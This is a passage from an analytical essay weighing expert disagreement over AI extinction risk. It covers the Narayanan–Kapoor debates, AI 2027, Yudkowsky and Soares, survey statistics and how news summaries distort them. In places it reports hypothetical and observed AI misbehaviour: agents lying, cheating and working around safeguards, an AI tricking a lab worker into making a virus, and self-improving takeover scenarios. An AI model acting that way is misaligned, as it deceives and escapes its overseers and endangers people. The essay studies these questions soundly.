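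The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a set of forecasts that nearly all concern ordinary events, which contribute only noise. Suppose an evaluator looked only at rare events, and a forecaster had given a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, yet by her own figures the probability of that was only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. A few hundred rare events can therefore reveal a gross exaggeration. But nobody has a few hundred events that resemble the end of humanity, so the problem is still the lack of similar cases.

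Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk, and some people in AI safety state a high p(doom) to show commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which may encourage forecasters to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. But a principle about who has to justify a policy cannot show that the estimates are too high.

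### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The first replies appeared under the essay, in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty counts against their position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how could they be confident about what would increase it? And shouldn't the policies also help if the risk is high? His first question is a good one, but Narayanan and Kapoor could withdraw their prediction about restrictions and keep the rest of their case.

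Another reader supported their argument by comparing AI with asteroids. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody intervenes, but AI would not exist without human activity. Companies also try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear what a world with no safety work would look like, and a policymaker would need that baseline to work out how much a policy reduces the risk.

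In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), a podcast host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. The criticism doesn't apply to their argument, because they accept in principle that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue only that current probability estimates for human extinction from AI have too little support.

Others deny that policymakers need an exact figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1 per cent chance that someone will build, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, so they want grounds for believing that the risk is 1 per cent and not, say, 0.01 per cent.

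In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in a much longer AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They now called catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue harmful goals that nobody intended, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it was. Early that year, for example, astronomers had given the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war was different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are.

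Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in AI. Alexander denied that nuclear war belongs in a separate category from AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters had differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. He conceded that AI is harder to forecast but saw only a difference of degree. He also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of inconsistency, because they want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, for which nobody has a precise model either.

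Alexander's main example was Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread and one that thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes fast. In Alexander's view, people who dismissed the pandemic as speculative were unsure whether it was dangerous but acted as if they were sure it was safe. The example shows how much harm this mistake can do but not how common it is, and Alexander also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when the feared disaster did not happen. Epidemiologists in 2020 also had earlier pandemics to learn from.

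A more sympathetic reply came in 2026 from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author is very worried about AI but shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's caution about evidence. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and science is similarly strict, which makes it slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the earth, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But the author suspects that governments with looser standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass thoughtful AI laws. Since there may not be eighty years to reach a consensus on AI, the author hopes that researchers can build one much faster by testing existing systems.

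The exchange has lasted more than two years, but the replies are uneven. When Narayanan and Kapoor responded to Alexander in September 2025, they did not return to his points about nuclear war or the pandemic. They do say that a sound method for deriving the numbers might change their minds. Their critics say governments cannot wait for one. The two sides therefore disagree about how much justification is enough, which is the kind of disagreement over method that Dascal expects in a controversy.

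### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Alexander's reply was also part of a broader exchange about how fast AI will change the world. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* appeared two weeks apart in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of applications and their adoption, and expect the whole process to take decades.

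To show that adoption is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because organisations that make serious decisions are cautious about safety. Alexander answered that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones, and cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such statistics cover many mundane tasks. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two sides therefore disagreed about how doctors were already using AI, as well as about how people would use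 it in ten years.

They also disagree about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He argued that machines that learned as efficiently from experience would not need decades, and he sees no reason why they should stop at the human level. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI within two to ten years and regards this as the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a side issue because they believe the main obstacles, such as regulation and the need for real-world trials, lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes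 able to improve itself.

The original essay made two testable predictions: that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, and that it would not do much better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to push human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point. By human ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, so the limit has little to do with biology. A critique posted in 2026, *ai is not normal technology*, discusses the same two predictions.

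For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls outside the AI model, such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. Alexander accepts these controls for today's systems, but he says using them against a system much cleverer than its supervisors would be like using a secure web connection to keep out a national intelligence service. He would also start preparing now even if the danger were 50 or 100 years away, as earlier generations should have prepared for antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such preparation is possible, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers.

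They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt that he had mostly talked past them and that they would do the same in reply. They think each side has its own vocabulary and its own idea of good evidence. In their view, the *AI 2027* group's question about what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 is meaningful only to people who already share that group's assumptions. They prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

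At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, five of them published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, based on a draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", or systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. They also agree that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require companies to disclose their safety measures.

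The disagreement that remains is about dates and what happens after them:

| | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What high test scores show | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | Little about whether AI can do the job |
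| What stops a dangerous system | Alignment, once AI is far above human level | Mainly other controls |

Evidence from the next few years will not easily show which of the two views is right. Both camps think AI systems may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, so high scores would surprise neither. Both also expect the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. The signatories are therefore trying to develop measurements that would show sooner which view is right. If they succeed and both sides accept the results, their controversy will become what Dascal calls a discussion.

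### Can anyone disprove the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they advise readers to judge the arguments themselves instead of counting experts. They add that widespread disagreement is to be expected in an immature field. Physicists who still argued about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, they argue, but AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists growing ever larger bombs this way while a third of the most decorated dismiss the others' warnings.

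The advice is sensible but limited. A layperson who cannot follow the technical steps can still notice which objections have gone unanswered, as Goldman suggests. Disagreement alone is weaker evidence than the comparison implies, because experts would also disagree if the question were unanswerable. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that many sceptics dismiss the concerns with little counterargument. That does not describe Narayanan and Kapoor, or the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in 2026 published an open letter with four arguments against superintelligence.

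Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that later GPT models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones and that the trend will at some point pass human intelligence. He also accused Pinker of making the same mistake since 2019. Alexander was responding to Pinker's reasons, but the exchange was starting to turn into a dispute, because he also announced that he would go on to impugn Pinker's honour and called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

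Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, has a more basic objection. She told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove, or it resembles a religious argument. In defense of the prediction, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone in a laboratory into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared building such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins everything. Soares considered such details beside the point, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people cannot imagine. His reply comes close to conceding Khlaaf's objection, since it means no failed scenario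 could count against the prediction of catastrophe.

A better reply is that people can test many of the steps toward catastrophe, even if they cannot test the catastrophe itself. Planned Obsolescence, though not responding to Khlaaf, lists several once-speculative questions that now have answers: whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run unsupervised. The public has also seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. If agents had never done this, the case for danger would be weaker. Khlaaf's objection still applies to the last step, from misbehaving software to everyone's death, which this reply does not cover.

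### Ten per cent or zero?

People seldom give reasons for one exact p(doom) over another. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the Princeton professor of the same surname). Narayanan put the probability at "literally zero", but he also saw a 5 per cent chance that every human body would be replaced with a silicon one by 2050, which many people would count as doom. His main reason was that competition between the owners of AI systems would prevent any one system from taking over. That argument is about whether a catastrophe could happen, and it would not help anyone choose between 5 and 10 per cent.

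Waiting will not settle how large the risk is either. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. If humanity survives the decade, her confidence in the 10 per cent estimate should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent (0.9 divided by 1.9).

| Claim | Named positions | Published work | Replies to reasons | Persistence | Agreed way to settle it | Verdict |
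|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, for the early steps | A controversy that sometimes becomes a dispute |
| When AI will match people at most work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, with measurements in preparation | A controversy |
| The probabilities are fit to guide policy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly a controversy |
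| The exact value of p(doom) | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Cannot tell | No | A spread of opinion |

Persistence is hard to judge for the last claim because people who repeat their numbers every year may not be responding to anyone. The exchange over the third claim could still develop. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, so they have not dropped the subject.

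### Who is an expert on extinction?

The table omits one test: whether a substantial share of specialists think each position is worth answering. Applying this test requires knowing who the specialists are, and the parties disagree about that too.

One candidate group is the people who build AI. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that these people must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that news coverage treats industry insiders as credible experts whether they promise wonders or predict doom, while ignoring critics or treating them only as sceptics. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, thinks most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Herbert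 Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, made a similar point to CNN about AI researchers' knowledge of nuclear weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust trained forecasters over AI researchers if they had to trust anyone's estimate. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests even more than the experts did.

Another option is to count only people with peer-reviewed work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and off-topic results, they had 81 papers. They judged many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated, and found that few authors considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. Their method gives an official a clear rule, but it would exclude *AI 2027* and nearly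 everything in the two exchanges above. Bareis and his colleagues themselves note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Weinel's idea of constitutive work is more useful here because it does not depend on where someone publishes.

It also helps to divide the question into narrower ones. A virologist can judge whether a pathogen is feasible, a machine learning researcher whether a system is likely to deceive its supervisors, and a weapons specialist whether anyone could reach the launch controls. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined such routes to catastrophe in 2025. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that they concluded AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this might change if militaries gave AI a part in launch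 decisions. Weinel's expertise criterion works well for these narrower questions. But nobody has experience relevant to Soares's question of what a mind far beyond ours could do, so an official cannot use the criterion to exclude either side.

### A resignation and two endorsements

In September 2026 the risk of AI catastrophe dominated the news after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

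All three statements were on the same side, and none was a reply to a critic. Prospect points out that the claims were years old. Coxon admitted that he found it very difficult to describe specific scenarios. Hinton had published his own figure long before, so readers who knew it learned little when he endorsed a similar one.

Coxon's resignation still suggests that he was sincere, and he had seen two leading companies from the inside. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon but found his account of the thinking at both companies plausible and disconcerting. An official could reasonably use such testimony when deciding how closely to supervise the companies. It has much less bearing on the probability of extinction, unless Coxon's view rests on results that outsiders have not seen.

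The attention did prompt some argument, including the objections from Khlaaf and Xing. But CNN's reporter put their remarks beside those of Soares and Larsen. Readers cannot tell from the report whether any of the four had seen what the others said, so it does not show a sustained exchange.

### Who might be manufacturing it?

Some critics believe that AI companies promote the fear of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments appeal to a childish style of thinking and help the companies recruit. These critics identify a motive, but nobody in these reports has produced a plan like the tobacco industry's memo on doubt. The charge also fits the history poorly, because Nick Bostrom described an AI that turns the earth into paper clips back in 2003, before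 OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings of September 2026 would make terrible marketing. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The article also notes that departing employees can gain from speaking out, through book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups. Neither the companies' incentives nor the employees' show whether the warnings are true.

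The opposite charge is that industry uses the debate to delay regulation. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, said industry had dominated nine closed-door "insight forums" on AI regulation, and called the forums a stalling tactic. Their complaint is about a political process that produced proposals instead of law, and is not evidence that anyone was feigning doubt or fear about catastrophe.

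Bareis and his colleagues report a related criticism, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms such as biased policing. The evidence for this is mixed. Their example is a Californian bill aimed at models so advanced that they did not yet exist, but the bill would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, so it is a poor example of industry avoiding regulation. The AI Futures Project adds that papers on issues such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. That count comes from an interested party, and it measures research, not the time legislators spend on each subject.

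Companies could also benefit from scepticism, as tobacco firms did. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, a position many developers would welcome. But they also signed the joint statement calling for compulsory disclosure, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they have answered their critics in public for over two years. Even if a company quoted them for its own purposes, an official would still have to address their arguments.

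## How do summaries of disagreement mislead?

Most people learn about the disagreement over AI from a headline, a list of numbers or a paragraph in a briefing, rather than from survey tables or the exchanges between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics. These summaries have to leave out nearly everything, and some omissions make one kind of disagreement look like another.

### One number for 1,321 answers

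In January 2024 AI Impacts issued a press release about its latest survey. The release gave both the median (5 per cent) and the mean (16 per cent) of 1,321 answers about the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Most newsrooms reported the median. Scientific American described that month's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience also reported 5 per cent but mistakenly called it the mean.

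Neither number alone shows how much the researchers differed. A reporter could have written in one sentence that half of them put the risk at 5 per cent or less and at least a quarter put it at 19 per cent or more. Readers would then have known that a sizeable group was far more worried than the headline suggests.

A set of medians can also fail to make sense as a forecast. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 respondents estimated the chances of five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence:

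| Long-run outcome for humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| Mostly bad | 15% | 18% |
| Neutral or nearly so | 20% | 21% |
| Mostly good | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Total | 75% | 100% |

Respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, but the medians add up to only 75, so nobody could coherently hold all five at once. The means do add up to 100, which makes them better for presenting the outcomes together, while the median is better for reporting the middle answer to a single question. Headlines about the 5 per cent also left out that the same respondents gave an extremely good outcome a higher chance than an extremely bad one.

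### From "at least 5 per cent" to "only 5 per cent"

In the same survey, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 per cent. News reports soon dropped the words "at least", which turned a minimum into an estimate. OODA Loop, in a passage that seems to come from New Scientist, wrote that almost 58 per cent of researchers saw "a 5 per cent chance" of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept the words in its headline but dropped them in the article. It also described the outcome as human extinction "and other AI related outcomes", leaving out that those other outcomes were extremely bad. The same day, Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) made the figure sound reassuring and reported that almost 58 per cent thought the threat was "about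 5%".

Roughly two-thirds of the researchers Business Insider counted as giving "about 5 per cent" had given at least twice that. Of all respondents to the survey, 37.8 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10 per cent or more. That leaves at most 20 per cent who could have given a figure from 5 up to 10, the range "about 5 per cent" might describe.

Statements about a 10 per cent threshold go wrong in the same way. "Half of researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance" becomes "researchers say 10 per cent", although the other half gave less and many in the first half gave far more. AI Impacts made a smaller mistake in a post reproduced by DailyAI, writing that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%" when the survey had counted those who gave 10 per cent or more. People like round numbers, so many probably answered exactly 10. Of the ten imaginary experts at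 the start, four gave at least 10 per cent but only two gave more.

The choice of threshold can sway readers even when the figures are accurate. Of the researchers, 58 per cent count as worried if the threshold is 5 per cent, but only 38 per cent do if it is 10 per cent. A writer who reports both results avoids choosing which camp appears to be the majority.

Summaries can also easily confuse the percentage of experts who predict an outcome with the probability that experts give it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The 5 per cent was the median probability that respondents gave to such an outcome. If one expert in twenty had predicted catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out, the median would have been zero. The 1,634 were the experts invited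 to take part, of whom 352 responded.

### Combining 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

Officials sometimes ask for a single figure that reflects everyone's opinion. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended with a median of 20 per cent and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. Anyone who combines these medians has to choose a rule for doing so, even if both groups get equal weight.

The simplest is the arithmetic mean. For *n* people with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

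(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Here that gives (0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10.1 per cent.

The other common rule works with odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). It takes their geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

The two groups' odds are 0.25 and 0.0012014. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

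The arithmetic mean suits an official who believes that one of the groups is right but has no idea which. She gives even chances to a risk of 20 per cent and a risk of 0.12 per cent, so by the laws of probability, her estimate should be 10.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent with their parts. Suppose the concerned group's 20 per cent consists of 19 for extinction and 1 for permanent loss of control, while the sceptics' 0.12 consists of 0.01 and 0.11. If the official averages each outcome separately and adds the results, she still gets 10.1. With the geometric rule, the separate results are 0.48 and 0.33 per cent, which add up to 0.81, less than half the 1.7 she gets by pooling the totals. A bettor could offer anyone who used all three numbers a set of bets that was certain to lose them money, known as a Dutch book.

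The main objection to the arithmetic mean is that the highest estimates dominate it. If the sceptics lowered their estimate a thousandfold, to 0.00012 per cent, the mean would fall only from 10.06 to 10.00 per cent. People who think the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters will find that hard to accept.

The geometric rule does respond to such changes, and it gives the same result whether the official pools the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something they consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their estimates rise to 71.4 and 1.2 per cent, which the geometric rule pools to 14.8 per cent. The official also gets 14.8 per cent if she pools the original estimates and then multiplies the pooled odds by ten. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 36 per cent if she pools last and 53 per cent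 if she pools first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence also favours the group that gave it a higher probability, so the official should no longer weight the groups equally. If she adjusts the weights properly, she gets 53 per cent either way.

But the geometric rule is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which nobody can check. The same thousandfold change by the sceptics would cut the pooled figure from 1.7 to about 0.05 per cent. A single answer of zero makes the pooled figure zero, whatever everyone else thinks. The figure for the ten imaginary experts, two of whom wrote 0, would therefore be zero, as if the panel saw no risk at all.

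Pooling the forecasts with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean favours one group. At the end of the project, the concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent, and the sceptics' highest was 2 per cent. The arithmetic mean falls within the concerned group's range and the geometric mean within the sceptics'. If a safety measure were worth its cost only when the risk exceeded 5 per cent, the choice of mean would determine whether to adopt it. A briefing should give the two groups' figures first. If it must also give a pooled figure, it should name the mean used and show the other's result.

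### Five kinds of 10 per cent

Pooling at least makes sense when everyone has answered the same question, as the two groups had, but the people on published lists of p(doom) values usually have not. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. It still puts their figures in one list, which also includes an entry for pulling the trigger ten times in Russian roulette. Anyone can calculate the chance of dying in that game (about 84 per cent, with a six-chamber revolver spun before each pull), but the researchers' figures are not based on any comparable calculation.

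Several estimates that have already come up would all appear on such a list at around 10 per cent:

| Source | Estimate | What would have to happen | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, allowing for others' views | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | Often left out | None stated |
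| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None |
| LEAP experts (median) | 10% | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
| Delphi panel, for each of 18 risks | More than 10% | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Business as usual |

These figures do not amount to agreement. Someone who accepted the Delphi panel's estimates could consistently think that human extinction was almost impossible.

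News reports do not always say what period a risk estimate covers. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) included Hubinger's ten-year limit, and said that such warnings had become more urgent because researchers were now attaching dates to them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gave Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent with no date. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Hinton had applied that range to the next 30 years. If the danger were spread evenly over that period, the chance in the first decade would be about 3 to 7 per cent, well below Hubinger's figure. Hinton may not think it is spread evenly, but a reader who sees only the two percentages will not know that they cover different periods.

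The same person can also appear with different numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives Hinton's personal estimate of above 50 per cent rather than the lower one in the table. Neither is wrong, but a compiler who records only one should say which it is.

A list of probabilities also leaves out people who refuse to give one. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have written more about these probabilities than most people who quote them, think nobody can justify one. Compilers could add a column for such positions, and they should record the outcome, deadline, condition and date of the statement for each number. They should not rank numbers that differ in these details.

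### Three out of five

Editors at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, regularly ask five experts a yes-or-no question. In October 2025 they asked whether AI poses an existential risk, and reported that three of the five said no.

That count is very weak evidence about the field. Suppose the editors had picked the five at random. If 60 per cent of experts would say no, exactly three out of five would do so 35 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent would say no, it would still happen 23 per cent of the time. A reader who started out thinking these two cases equally likely should end up only 60 per cent confident that most experts say no. Editors do not choose contributors at random, so the count justifies even less confidence than that.

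A count also depends on who qualifies as an expert. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 62.3 per cent of researchers whose work had at least 100 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more. Among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, the share was 48 per cent. An editor could truthfully report either that most experts see a risk that large or that most don't, depending on whether the editor defines expertise by citations or by years in the field.

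The yes-or-no question can also place people who agree about the probability on opposite sides of the tally. Two people who both put the risk at 5 per cent could easily answer differently, because one thinks 5 per cent is plainly a risk and the other thinks the event probably won't happen.

Unlike surveys, the format gives each of the five experts several paragraphs to explain their answer, but none of them replies to another. Readers would learn more if the editors kept the explanations, dropped the score and asked each expert to respond to one of the others.

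### Does a wide spread mean that nobody knows?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 299 researchers how likely they thought it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Nine per cent chose the highest of five bands (81 to 100 per cent), and 20, 24, 24 and 23 per cent chose the other four, in descending order. This distribution is almost flat, but disagreement on one question doesn't show that the field can't agree on anything. Yudkowsky and Soares make a milder version of that inference when they treat disagreement about AI risk as what one should expect from an immature science.

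The spread in the AI Impacts survey shows only that respondents gave different answers to one question. The people in the top and bottom bands may have thought hard about it and reached opposite conclusions, in which case at least one side must be badly mistaken about the argument. Or most of them may have been guessing. LEAP asks each person for a range of estimates, but AI Impacts asked for a single band, so its figures can't show which of these is true.

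On other questions the same survey found a good deal of agreement. Eighty-six per cent of respondents thought that Stuart Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 5 per cent thought the problem was not real. They disagreed about how valuable it was to work on compared with other problems in AI, with 31 per cent saying more valuable, 30 per cent less and 39 per cent equally. A fair summary would report both the agreement and the disagreement, which would be more useful to an official than hearing only that experts are divided.

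### Two guests in a studio

Another way to misreport a spread is to turn it into a debate between two equal sides. In *Balance as Bias*, the standard study of this error, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined how the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They drew a random sample of 636 articles from about 3,500 and coded how the relevant ones presented the causes of warming.

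About 53 per cent of these articles gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to warming and that natural changes could account for it. Another 35 per cent presented both views but stressed the human contribution, 6 per cent presented only the human contribution, and 6 per cent stressed doubts about it. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had found that human activity was having a discernible effect on the climate. Journalists who followed their profession's rule of giving both sides a hearing therefore misled readers about the state of the science.

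Boykoff and Boykoff could call this coverage biased because they could compare it with the climate panel's assessment. No comparable assessment has established where the evidence on AI catastrophe points. In the December 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more and 49 per cent put it lower, so a producer who invites one guest from each group roughly matches the survey. That even split might still badly misrepresent the evidence, but a critic who calls it false balance is usually assuming the answer to the question under debate. Worried researchers and sceptics could each use the charge to keep the other side off the air.

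The charge does apply to narrower questions that already have an answer. If one guest claimed that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction and the other denied it, the host should not leave the matter open, because three waves of surveys show that many researchers do worry about it.

A two-sided debate can distort the dispute over AI risk even when it has the right number of people on each side, because their views overlap. Grace and her colleagues found that 68 per cent of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least that chance to extremely good outcomes. A programme that presents optimists as dismissing the danger therefore misrepresents nearly half of them. The producer could ask each guest for a probability, and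 for the strongest point on the other side, before deciding that the guests represent opposite camps.

### The argument behind a median

Writers who try not to exaggerate a disagreement can end up hiding it. The median answer to the 2023 question about the argument for an intelligence explosion fell in the middle band, so a journalist could report that researchers give the argument about an even chance. But only 24 per cent of respondents chose that band, while nearly half thought the argument unlikely to be right and 29 per cent thought it likely.

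Repeating a result can make it look more like a consensus than it is. AI Impacts defends its headline figure by pointing out that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians. This is good evidence that the median does not depend on one odd wording, but it does not show how far apart the respondents were. Grace told New Scientist, as quoted by OODA Loop, that a "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. She was right to discourage readers from taking the number too seriously, but "general" is a strong word when 42 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 per cent chance and some of them may have meant a chance too small to matter.

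Wording can also make a group sound smaller than it is. A Gizmodo caption said that "some researchers" gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction through a failure to control AI, when 51.4 per cent of those who answered that question did.

A reader who saw only a 2023 median of "about even" would not know that there was an argument over an intelligence explosion, or what the two sides' reasons were. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, describes that argument as it stood in the autumn of 2026. The writer Ramez Naam thinks an explosion is not imminent, partly because OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas built an economic model and concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, METR studied Anthropic's internal records and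 guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to yield to AI much as mathematics has.

### How far off is an intelligence explosion?

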